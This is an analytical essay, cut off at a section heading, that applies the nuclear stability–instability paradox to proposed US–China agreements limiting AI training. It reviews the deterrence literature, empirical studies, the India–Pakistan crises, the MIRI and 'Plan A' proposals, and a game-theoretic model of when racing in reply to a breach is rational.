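# The Stability–Instability Paradox and Cheating on Mutual AI Restraint

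## The nuclear paradox and the AI agreements it might apply to

The stability–instability paradox is the claim, from nuclear deterrence theory, that lesser aggression becomes safer as two rivals become more certain to avoid the worst conflict between them. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set it out in 1965, when the rivals were the United States and the Soviet Union. Two nuclear-armed states that both dread all-out war are unlikely to start one over a border skirmish, which makes starting a skirmish less risky.

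The same reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence. Two research groups have published detailed proposals for a restraint agreement under which the United States and China would limit the training of advanced AI and check each other's compliance. No such agreement is in force. The case for one rests largely on the belief that racing, with both countries developing AI at full speed and no agreed limits, could end in catastrophe for everyone. But if both governments came to believe this, each would be reluctant to resume racing, and either could take the other's reluctance into account when deciding whether to cheat.

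### Deterrence and the paradox

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with losses greater than its gains. The threat must be credible, meaning that the attacker must believe the other state would carry it out. In his 1991 essay *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis observes that other states are most likely to believe a threat when the state making it can carry it out without losing too much.

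A second strike is a state's nuclear retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), both sides could still deliver a second strike after the worst surprise attack, so each can destroy the other no matter who fires first. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* dates MAD between the superpowers to 1968. Ten years earlier, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter had warned that deterrence was "not automatic" and would be much harder to achieve in the 1960s than most people believed.

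"Ruinous for both sides" has a fairly exact meaning in this literature. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis distinguishes two senses of winning a war. A country may end the war better off than it began, or only better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the war. Britain and France did not profit from the Second World War, but they ended it far better off than they would have been under Nazi domination, so it made sense for them to fight. Jervis argues that no country could win an all-out nuclear war even in this weaker sense, because it would end up worse off than if it had given way.

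Snyder's essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", argued that nuclear weapons had modified the traditional balance of power without ending it, so that a balance of terror now lay over the older balance of conventional forces. The paradox is about how stability in the balance of terror affects everything beneath it, and the argument has three steps.

1. All-out war is ruinous for both sides. This requires a secure second strike on each side, since a state that could disarm its rival in one blow might hope to win.
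2. Neither side will therefore escalate to all-out war over a limited attack. A government that has lost a strip of territory and replies with its whole arsenal will lose its cities as well. Its rival knows this and discounts the threat.
3. Lesser aggression therefore costs less. The aggressor still has to reckon with a local defense, sanctions or a limited counterattack, but it can mostly leave the largest possible punishment out of its calculations.

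Jervis restated the argument several times. In 1988 he reported a common view among strategists that a threat of all-out retaliation is believable only against an all-out attack, so nuclear weapons keep the nuclear peace and may even make lower levels of violence easier. He noted that some observers explained Soviet interventions in Africa this way, arguing that the nuclear stalemate protected the Soviet Union when it made moves it would otherwise have found too risky. His 1991 version credits Snyder and emphasizes credibility. If the strategic nuclear balance is very stable, neither side can credibly threaten an all-out attack in response to anything short of an unlimited strike on itself. American planners saw Western Europe, which the United States had promised to defend, as the exposed position. The strategist Colin Gray concluded that the United States could not accept that much stability.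 The definition has changed little since. NIDS's *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter from the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, describes nuclear stability based on mutual vulnerability as destabilizing the lower levels of conflict.

Jervis himself thought the argument incomplete. He wrote in 1991 that it would hold if levels of violence were "hermetically sealed off from each other", but they are not. Once fighting starts, nobody can be sure where it will stop, so a limited reply carries some chance of an all-out war that neither side intends. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Jervis's example is the shooting down of an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. A local Soviet officer ordered the attack against Moscow's wishes, and it convinced President Kennedy that the confrontation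 had become too dangerous to continue.

A little notation shows where the disagreement lies. Let *L* be the cost to the attacker of a local fight, *W* the cost of all-out war, and *q* the probability that the one turns into the other. The attacker's expected cost is then

*L* + *q* × *W*.

Snyder argues that *q*, the chance of escalation, falls as both sides come to see *W*, the harm from all-out war, as unbearable. Jervis replies that *q* never reaches zero, and that even a very small *q* matters when *W* is large enough. If an attacker would lose ten thousand times as much in all-out war as in the local fight (an invented figure), a one-in-ten-thousand chance of escalation doubles its expected losses. So the paradox gives a reason to expect small aggression to be safer than it would be if one side were willing to escalate, but it cannot show that small aggression is safe.

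### Two proposed restraint agreements

The stricter of the two proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) drafts a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that runs the agreement through an executive council and brings in as many other countries as it can.

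The main limits apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and inspectors monitor them.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need neither.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

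The ban's threshold is low by the standards of recent models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the threshold. The cap on unmonitored chips is also tight, but it leaves some room. If each chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision, sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only eighteen days to reach 10^22. A laboratory that respected the chip limit could therefore complete a run that required approval without seeking it, in under three weeks and outside any monitored building. This would be a small breach, where a breach is any violation of the agreed limits.

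Compute limits also become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If the trend continued for four years, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that uses about eighty times as much compute today. They therefore propose restricting research into better training methods as well, and checking compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Violators would first face diplomacy and sanctions, and other parties could go as far as disrupting their projects.

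They acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. They also acknowledge that, because the draft lets countries keep their AI chips, a state that decided to ignore the agreement might build superintelligence quickly, leaving the others little time to act. They expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a rival's covert project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. An injured state would face a similar choice after any serious breach.

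The other proposal would slow AI development without stopping it for good. *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan starts in 2029, after a presidential election dominated by AI.

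Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that a distrustful rival hides the remaining 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can, and calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

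The limits change over time. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, both countries first declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, while the weights stay closed. From the early 2030s, a ceiling on capabilities applies to everyone, and the two governments raise it together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most gifted humans, so that AI systems at that level can work on making more powerful ones safe. If the deal collapses, each country is supposed to lose its data centers, which the plan calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

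Plan A lets AI development continue on the grounds that a complete halt probably wouldn't last. It cites the START treaties on nuclear arms, which fell apart after thirty years, and predicts that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse "within a decade or so" into another race. Critics doubt that Plan A would do much better. Semafor likened it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can show whether a state has violated an obligation but cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. His objection also matters for the paradox, because Washington could learn through perfect monitoring that Beijing had cheated, or the reverse, and still have to decide what to do about it.

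The two agreements differ in what counts as a small breach. Under MIRI's draft, it might be an unapproved run of 10^23 FLOP or a seventeenth chip in an unmonitored room. Under Plan A, it might be a few thousand undeclared chips or a model somewhat above the current ceiling, and the two governments could disagree about whether the model had exceeded it.

### Carrying the paradox over

Writers on AI have borrowed from nuclear deterrence, mostly to ask how one state could stop another's project by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that seeks sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Tom Davidson's argument in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is closer to the paradox. He doubts that a state harmed by a violation would destroy the violator's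 data centers if it would then lose its own. Few have applied Snyder's argument to an agreement on AI. The correspondences below are analogies, and each needs testing.

| Nuclear rivalry | Restraint agreement on AI |
|---|---|
| All-out nuclear war | Racing: both sides develop AI at full speed with no agreed limits |
| Mutual assured destruction | A belief on both sides that racing would probably end in catastrophe |
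| Border attack or proxy war | Small breach, such as an unapproved training run or a hidden cluster |
| Disarming first strike | Breakout: a breach large enough to win a decisive lead if nobody answers it |
| Secure second strike | The ability to catch up after discovering a breach |
| Limited military reply | Graded response: a punishment short of racing, scaled to the breach |

The argument rests mostly on treating racing as the counterpart of all-out war, which is also where the analogy is weakest. A nuclear reply destroys the attacker, but it restores nothing the injured state has lost and brings the attacker's missiles down on that state. Racing in reply also endangers both sides, because an AI system that nobody can control threatens everyone, whichever country built it. Yet racing may also help the injured state regain the position it lost. A government that resumes full-speed development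 after a rival's breach both punishes the rival and competes with it, and it might do so to compete even if it had no interest in punishment.

This casts doubt on the second step of the argument. Tolerating a border attack is plainly better than all-out nuclear war, but a government could believe that an AI race would be terribly dangerous and still prefer it to waiting while its rival pulled ahead, much as Britain and France preferred a terrible war to the alternative. The injured state's choice depends heavily on how much it could lose from the breach, and a border skirmish is a poor guide to that loss.

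A nuclear war and an AI race would also differ in speed. Jervis stressed in 1988 that nuclear weapons could do their damage within days or even hours, whereas the two sides in a conventional war can always open talks before their losses become unbearable. An AI race would presumably take months or years, so, as in a conventional war, the two governments could stop partway and restore their limits. The threat to race is therefore easier to begin carrying out than the threat of a nuclear strike, and perhaps less frightening.

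So the nuclear argument alone cannot settle the AI case. If the United States and China had agreed to limit AI training, and both believed an unrestrained race would be catastrophic, could one of them breach the limits slightly and expect the other not to start racing in response?

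## How well the paradox holds between nuclear rivals

Scholars have tested the paradox on nuclear-armed rivals for decades and still disagree about whether it holds and how it is supposed to work. Some argue that small attacks are safe because they will not lead to nuclear war, while others argue that small attacks succeed because of the risk that they could.

### Red lines and brinkmanship

Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, sets out both versions, using labels from Christopher Watterson's work on the 1999 Kargil War. In the red-line model, which follows Snyder's three steps, fear of nuclear war caps escalation, so small attacks are safe, and their outcome depends on who is stronger on the ground. The brinkmanship model has no cap. The attacker deliberately makes what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, and hopes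 that its rival will make concessions to escape the risk. The outcome then depends on resolve, which is how much risk of nuclear war each side will accept to get its way.

The two models have opposite implications for policy. A step that makes nuclear war less likely, such as a hotline between capitals, also makes small attacks safer if the red-line model is right, but it takes away some of the attacker's leverage if the brinkmanship model is right.

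Johnson reports that the red-line model dominates scholarship and policymaking, but he thinks it greatly overstates how reliable the cap is. Like Jervis, he argues that leaders cannot fully control a fight once it has started. Each side tends to see its own troop movements as harmless and the other's as hostile, so both can escalate while each believes it is the restrained one. He doubts that better technology will help, and borrows Jervis's comparison to drivers playing Chicken, who would drive faster if they had better brakes. His own evidence is a pair of fictional scenarios in which AI-enabled weapons turn a clash between the United States and China over Taiwan into a nuclear exchange that neither intended. He offers them as illustrations, not predictions, so they show how the cap could fail but not how likely that is. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that doesn't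 settle the question either, because we would expect it whether the cap were solid or the risk were real but small.

Even an unreliable cap on escalation can encourage attacks if leaders believe in it. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) notes that the theory concerns the chance of escalation that decision-makers perceive, and that their perceptions may change. Johnson's criticism is therefore mainly about how dangerous small attacks are, not whether nuclear weapons make them more common. Researchers can try to answer the second question by counting attacks.

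### What the counts show

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) is the best-known attempt to test the paradox. Rauchhaus used records of militarized disputes to compare pairs of states in which both, one, or neither had nuclear weapons. When only one state had them, disputes and wars were both more likely. When both did, the odds of war dropped steeply, but the two states took more risks in lower-intensity disputes. The paradox predicts this pattern, and Rauchhaus presented the result as support for it.

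Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller then reran the analysis with his data and code in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), and both halves of the pattern disappeared. Pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor were they significantly more or less belligerent at low levels of conflict.

Two things account for most of the disagreement. The first is a computational error. The earlier work implied that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, and Bell and Miller (2013), in an account of the replication, trace the inflated figure to that error. The figure was implausible anyway, because the world has accumulated little more than a thousand pair-years in which both states had nuclear weapons, far too few to distinguish a one-in-a-million annual risk of war from a one-in-ten-thousand risk. The second, which Bell and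 Miller also point out, is that nuclear states have other reasons to avoid fighting each other. Most of them are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers is ruinous.

States often build nuclear weapons because they already have a dangerous enemy. A pair like India and Pakistan will therefore have a lot of conflict after both get the bomb, but they would probably have had a lot without it too. When Bell and Miller account for each pair's history of conflict before it went nuclear, the apparent rise in low-level fighting disappears.

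Their correction leaves a further problem, described in *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021). Both studies compare nuclear pairs with every other pair of states in the world, and most of those pairs have no reason to fight and no prospect of getting the bomb. The record of Tanzania and Turkey is weak evidence of how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith's figures for 1954 to 2010 show how lopsided the comparison is. Their conflict score combines the level of hostility with the number of deaths, and a year without a militarized dispute scores zero.

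| Pairs of states | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, both nuclear | 21 | 3.54 |
| United States–China, both nuclear | 47 | 1.09 |
| United States–Soviet Union/Russia, both nuclear | 57 | 1.00 |
| United States–Pakistan, both nuclear | 21 | 0.93 |
| Soviet Union/Russia–China, both nuclear | 47 | 0.80 |
| All 44 pairs with two nuclear states | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| All 1,627 pairs with one nuclear state | 51,484 | 0.04 |
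| All 13,813 pairs with none | 513,622 | 0.01 |

In the last column, the average conflict for nuclear pairs is about twenty-five times that for pairs without nuclear weapons, but a handful of rivalries account for most of it. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict at all, including Britain and France. Multiplying the averages by the pair-years shows that the five pairs at the top of the table account for roughly 85% of all the conflict among nuclear states, and India and Pakistan alone for more than a quarter.

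Bailo and Goldsmith address this problem with a method called synthetic control. For each rivalry, they look for a weighted mixture of other pairs of states whose combined conflict record closely matches the rivalry's in the years before both rivals had nuclear weapons. They then use the mixture's record after that date to estimate what would have happened without the second arsenal. Their synthetic India–Pakistan is about 57% Egypt–Israel and 32% Greece–Turkey, with most of the rest from Nicaragua–Costa Rica. They could do this for three rivalries.

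- India and Pakistan became a nuclear pair in 1990. Conflict then jumped well above the synthetic estimate, which hardly moved.
- China and India became one in 1988. Conflict afterwards stayed close to the estimate, near zero.
- For North Korea and the United States they use 2006. Conflict afterwards was lower than the estimate, though only four years of data were available.

So one of the three cases fits the paradox. The result for India and Pakistan also needs some care, because the scale for deaths stops at 1,000. The wars of 1965 and 1971 killed more people than the Kargil war, but all three get the top score. Kargil stands out in a five-year average because the years before it were violent too. The jump in the graph therefore reflects steady fighting more than deadlier wars, which is still roughly what the paradox predicts.

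The paradox may hold only under certain conditions. Bailo and Goldsmith derive some from a formal model by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which an attacker that uses more force improves its chances in a conventional fight but also raises the risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the dispute gains most from nuclear weapons, because they make the outcome depend on resolve rather than strength. Pakistan fits that description in its dispute over Kashmir. China and India do not, because neither cared enough about their border to run large risks. The absence of an effect there is therefore consistent with the conditions. North Korea also fits the description, but conflict did not rise. The conditions explain two of the three cases, which is only a weak test of them.

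Other studies of whether nuclear weapons embolden their owners do not support the theory any better. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states hold back from violence, but that the weapons have little effect on how often crises occur. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when just one state in a pair was nuclear, but Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, shows that their result depends heavily on including every pair of states in the world. Suh (2022) summarizes that work in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, reporting that nuclear states are on average no more likely than others to start militarized disputes, and less likely to be involved in them.

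The best recent evidence for the paradox comes from indirect conflicts, which these datasets mostly left out. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked this distinct and common form of limited war. After adding a measure of it, they find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. This makes sense if the states are choosing the forms of conflict least likely to bring their own armies into contact. A study of direct clashes could therefore find no evidence of the paradox because the aggression had shifted to indirect conflict.

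### India and Pakistan

Much of the evidence comes from India and Pakistan. Both could probably have assembled nuclear weapons by the late 1980s. At about that time an uprising began in Indian-held Kashmir, largely in response to rigged elections and other Indian misrule, and Pakistan trained and armed the insurgents. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions near Kargil, taking a strip 8 to 12 kilometers deep along a 150-kilometer front.

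India fought to recover the ground, raising its force in the sector from fewer than ten infantry battalions in May 1999 to more than fifty by late July. But it ruled out widening the war by opening a new front elsewhere, which it had done in 1965 in response to a Pakistani attack on Kashmir. More than a thousand soldiers died before Pakistan withdrew under a US-brokered arrangement.

Most scholars see this as an example of the paradox. Kapur, who gives the most detailed account of these events, thinks they have the mechanism backwards. His argument starts from the Cold War. In 1955 NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions in Europe, while the Soviet Union had about 30 in Eastern Europe and at least 60 more in its western territory. Western planners feared that if nuclear war became unthinkable, the Soviet Union could use this advantage to win a conventional war. Nuclear stability would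 have helped the aggressor because the aggressor had the stronger conventional forces.

In South Asia, the weaker state, Pakistan, wants to change the border. Kapur estimates that Pakistan might do well for the first few weeks of a war, but India has about twice as many combat aircraft and active troops and would win a long one. If both governments were sure that no conventional war could turn nuclear, India could answer a raid like Kargil with an invasion, which should make Pakistan more cautious. Pakistan's boldness makes sense only if India fears that an invasion would end in nuclear war.

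Splitting *q*, the chance of escalation, in two makes the disagreement clearer. *q* now means only the chance that a limited attack leads directly to nuclear war, and *f* is the chance that a full-scale conventional reply does. Any attacker wants *q* to be low. A strong attacker, like the Soviet Union in Europe, is happy for *f* to be low as well, since it expects to win the conventional war. A weak attacker needs *f* to be high enough to worry its rival, because fear of nuclear war keeps the stronger side from replying with its full conventional force. *f* need not be large, because Jervis's point about small risks of an enormous loss applies here to India.

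Kapur supports this with interviews. Benazir Bhutto, twice Pakistan's prime minister, told him in 2004 that senior army officers had believed Pakistan's deterrent would prevent India from resorting to conventional war. Jalil Jilani, the foreign ministry's director general for South Asia, said that the possibility of a conflict getting "out of hand" had deterred India and given other countries a stake in the region's peace. Pakistan hoped that outsiders, alarmed by the nuclear danger, would mediate over Kashmir.

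Bailo and Goldsmith are skeptical of this kind of evidence. They note that believing nuclear weapons deter India is different from being emboldened by them, and that Bhutto was out of office during Kargil. The second point is fair for Kargil but less so for the insurgency, since by Kapur's account Pakistan's large program of support got going after Bhutto first took office. India's motives are just as hard to determine. The general who led its army during Kargil said that India stayed on its own side of the line mainly to win international support. Sumit Ganguly, a political scientist, dismisses that explanation and argues in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* (2008) that nuclear weapons were critical in keeping both the 1999 crisis and that of 2001–02 from becoming full-scale war. Bailo and Goldsmith see no way to decide between such claims on the available evidence, and they are probably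 right about India's motives. But Kapur's logic still holds, in that a low risk of nuclear war cannot by itself explain why a weaker state would attack a stronger one.

The Kargil operation also failed, although nuclear weapons may have protected Pakistan from invasion. Pakistan lost hundreds of soldiers, was diplomatically isolated and gave back the territory. Its leaders had expected foreign support and got almost none, and the quarrel between the army and the civilian government contributed to a coup that October.

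Kapur reports that after Kargil many Indian officials came to regard Pakistan's nuclear threats as bluff. One senior officer told him they believed "Pakistan will not use nuclear weapons until it is half gone". George Fernandes, a former defense minister, reasoned that a nuclear exchange would kill part of India's population but might wipe Pakistan out, so Pakistan was very unlikely to start one. Indian estimates of *f* were therefore falling, and under Kapur's theory this should have made India respond more boldly. After militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India mobilized for an offensive into Pakistan but did not attack.

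Later crises escalated further. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. India bombed a site near Balakot, its first air strike on Pakistan's undisputed territory since the 1971 war. Pakistan launched its own air raid the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot, whom it returned within days. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, also in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on May 7 fired missiles at nine sites, some of them in Pakistan's Punjab province. The two countries then attacked each other's air bases with missiles and drones before agreeing to a ceasefire on May 10.

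The Friday Times' *Strategic Stability and Deterrence in South Asia* uses the paradox to explain Kargil, the 2002 standoff and the 2019 crisis, on the grounds that strategists in both countries agree nuclear war would be too destructive, so conventional clashes seem manageable. The 2025 fighting can be read the same way, but India's responses have changed since Kargil. In 2005 Kapur could describe India as a state that refused to answer with strikes across the border. By 2025 it had done so twice, on a larger scale the second time, without invading and without a nuclear reply. Pakistan's nuclear weapons may still deter an invasion, but they no longer deter missile strikes. India's growing boldness has several possible causes, including more accurate weapons and domestic politics, and two crises are a small basis for generalizing. Still, if the pattern lasts, small attacks will be riskier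 for the attacker than they were when the victim could only invade or be patient.

### Keeping a war limited

Whether a small war stays separate from nuclear war depends partly on geography. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, compare a possible war in maritime East Asia with the war NATO feared in Europe, and conclude that limited war is more likely in East Asia. They summarize the reasons for a general audience in *The Geography of a U.S.-China War* (2025).

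Central Europe was compact, urban and full of military targets. A war there would have moved fast and killed a great many people, and battlefield targets would have been hard to separate from strategic ones, so neither side expected to keep it limited. NATO would have needed hundreds of battlefield nuclear weapons to stop a significant part of the Soviet tank force, and using them might have killed a million people. The stakes were also enormous, because Soviet control of Western Europe would have been a geopolitical disaster for the United States.

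Washington also tried to weaken the separation. As Kapur describes it, American troops in Europe served partly as a tripwire, ensuring that any invasion would involve the United States from the first day. Tactical nuclear weapons were placed where an advancing army would force NATO to use them or lose them. Plans for limited nuclear strikes were meant to make it more believable that the United States would deliberately use nuclear weapons. Kapur credits these measures with keeping the Soviet Union from attacking. The evidence for that is weak, because a Soviet leadership that never wanted to invade would have behaved the same way. Still, the United States had a clear reason for the measures. It could not make an all-out response to a small attack attractive, so it tried to make such a response hard to avoid.

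Taiwan differs from Europe in nearly every respect. Because it is an island, both sides could imagine confining a war to it and to the surrounding sea and sky. The United States has no tripwire forces there and has given no ironclad guarantee. Losing Taiwan would be bad for the United States but would not threaten its existence, so Chinese leaders might persuade themselves that the Americans would stay out. Hiim and Tunsjø think that even a limited use of nuclear weapons is more likely than it was in Europe, because a strike on an aircraft carrier at sea could change the course of a battle without destroying a city. Some boundaries would be hard to agree on, such as whether Japanese bases or the Chinese mainland are off limits.

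No such war has happened, so this argument rests on geography rather than observed behavior. It also seems to conflict with Johnson's scenarios, in which a war in the same strait escalates out of control. Both can be right, because the paradox requires only that leaders believe they can limit a war, and they may find after starting one that they cannot.

That suggests the paradox should be strong only when both sides believe the smaller conflict can be kept separate from nuclear war. An island location helps to separate them, as does fighting through proxies, which fits Atwell and Logan's result. Tripwire forces and crowded battlefields make them harder to separate. Kapur's case qualifies this condition for a weak attacker, whose own small attack must seem separate from nuclear war, while the victim's strongest conventional reply must seem to risk it.

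### From armed clashes to treaty breaches

The statistical results concern only armed force. Rauchhaus and his critics used records of threats, military displays, clashes and battle deaths, which would not include a secret training run. Bell and Miller's conclusion is therefore no reason to assume that a restraint agreement would be safe from small breaches, nor is Rauchhaus's a reason to expect many. The record of arms-treaty violations is more relevant evidence.

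Much of the danger that Johnson and Jervis describe, as in the U-2 incident over Cuba, also arises only when armed forces are in contact. A hidden cluster of chips puts no soldiers within range of each other. Unless a race can begin unintentionally, someone in the injured government has to decide to start one. A violator therefore has more reason to think a small breach won't lead to a race than an army has to think a border raid won't lead to war.

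The separation condition should carry over, since it concerns beliefs, not weapons. Hiim and Tunsjø's reasoning that limits hold more easily where both sides can recognize them should carry over too. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is a clearer limit than the waters around Taiwan, although violations are much harder to detect. Indirect conflict also has a plausible counterpart. A government might breach an agreement through a nominally private company or a data center in a third country, and deny responsibility if inspectors found the breach.

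Kapur's argument about relative strength may be the most useful, although nobody seems to have applied it to AI agreements. A state can punish a breach without racing, for example by imposing sanctions or cutting off chip supplies. A violator that expects to withstand such punishments would want racing to be unthinkable, as the Soviet Union would have wanted nuclear war to be. A violator that would suffer badly from them, like Pakistan facing an Indian invasion, would want racing to remain a real danger, so that the other side hesitates to punish it harshly for fear of wrecking the agreement. If this inference is right, mutual certainty that nobody will race helps only the violators that can withstand the lesser punishments.

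The strip of mountain that Pakistan took at Kargil threatened Indian supply lines in Kashmir, but it brought Pakistan no closer to winning a nuclear war. An illegal training run, by contrast, uses the same chips, methods and researchers as an attempt at breakout, and its results may make the next attempt easier. Even a small breach can therefore add to what the injured state stands to lose by waiting, which gives that state more reason to respond.

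## When racing in reply is worse than doing nothing

A state that catches its rival breaking an agreement must either race, accepting the danger that both sides signed the agreement to avoid, or keep to the limits while the rival pulls ahead. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a game around this choice in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the game, a leading country and a follower have agreed to pause frontier AI development, and Gan asks when either would gain by secretly starting again at full speed.

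### Four outcomes and their values

Each country ends up with one of four payoffs, which depend on the following inputs:

- Y is the value a country places on surviving, leaving aside who controls advanced AI.
- Z is the extra value of having strategic control to itself.
- χ is the share of control it expects if neither side breaks away from the other.
- c is the cost of developing AI at full speed, and d is the smaller cost of pausing.
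- p0, p1 and p2 are the probabilities of catastrophe when neither country, one country or both countries advance.

A catastrophe destroys all of Y and Z, but a country bears its costs whether or not one occurs. In arbitrary units, Gan's baseline sets Y at 1, Z at 4, the cost of advancing at 0.8 and the cost of pausing at 0.2. It sets χ at one half and the three probabilities at 10%, 20% and 40%.

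| Payoff | What happens | Formula | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Both countries pause | (1 − p0)(Y + χZ) − d | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| T | This country breaks out and the rival waits | (1 − p1)(Y + Z) − c | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| R | Both countries race | (1 − p2)(Y + χZ) − c | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| S | This country waits while the rival breaks out | (1 − p1)Y − d | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

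In Gan's game, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 under mutual restraint and 1.0 in a race, but it would get 3.2 by breaking out of the agreement if the other did not respond. The agreement therefore needs a deterrent, which is the threat to resume racing if inspectors find a breakout in time.

### When the threat is credible

Suppose the inspectors have just reported a breakout. The injured country has already paid for the monitoring, so that cost no longer affects its decision. It will race if R is larger than S:

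(1 − p2)(Y + χZ) − c > (1 − p1)Y − d.

Moving everything except the strategic stake to the right-hand side gives Gan's Proposition 3:

(1 − p2)χZ > (c − d) + (p2 − p1)Y.

The left side is the value of the share of control the country recovers by racing, multiplied by the chance that anyone survives. The right side is the added expense of development plus the added risk to everything the country values apart from control. In the baseline, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so racing in reply is better than doing nothing, even though it doubles the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%.

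This is Jervis's weaker test of winning a war, which a country passes if it does better by fighting than by giving way. Jervis holds that no country could pass it in an all-out nuclear war, so anyone applying the paradox to nuclear weapons can assume that S exceeds R. With Gan's baseline numbers, a country can "win" an AI race in this sense, so the paradox does not apply.

It does apply if the race is dangerous enough. Gan does not report a cutoff, but one follows from the formulas. With the other inputs at their baseline values, S stays at 0.6, while R falls by 0.03 for every percentage point added to p2, so R equals S when p2 is about 53%. Above that, a country that discovers a breakout does better to sit still, and a rival that knows this can break out without expecting a race.

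That calculation holds the danger from a lone violator at 20%. If one country advancing alone is instead just as dangerous as two countries racing, so that p1 equals p2, the last term in Proposition 3 disappears, because the injured country cannot make the world safer by holding back. The condition becomes 2 × (1 − p2) > 0.6, and the threat fails only when the chance of catastrophe passes 70%, and then only because of the development costs. If racing cost no more than pausing, a country facing such a violator would always gain by racing in reply, however likely the catastrophe.

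So the answer depends on how much danger the reply adds, as well as on how dangerous a race is overall. With Gan's other inputs, the threat always holds if a race carries less than a 50% chance of catastrophe and never holds above 70%. In between, it depends on how dangerous a lone violator would be. Two governments that both put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 60% can therefore respond differently. If one thinks a lone violator would carry a 20% chance, it waits, because waiting is worth 0.6 and racing 0.4. If the other thinks a lone violator would carry a 50% chance, it races, because waiting is then worth only 0.3 and racing is still worth 0.4.

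It isn't obvious which estimate is better. If the main danger is that someone loses control of a very powerful system, one reckless project may be enough to cause it, and a second adds little risk. If the danger comes mostly from haste, a violator with no competitor close behind could take more time to be careful, and racing in reply would remove that option. A race could also lead to sabotage or war between the two countries.

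Published models differ on this point. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one country's acceleration is enough to bring the whole shared risk. In their model, coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and both countries suffer a harm c from risky AI if either one accelerates. (In Gan's model, c is a development cost.) Once the rival has accelerated, the injured country suffers c whatever it does. By accelerating too, it raises its chance of coming first from some lower figure x to one half, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). Because the harm is the same either way, racing in reply is the better choice even if the harm is enormous. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations, and write that the game would change if the risk rose when both countries accelerated.

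### From prisoner's dilemma to chicken

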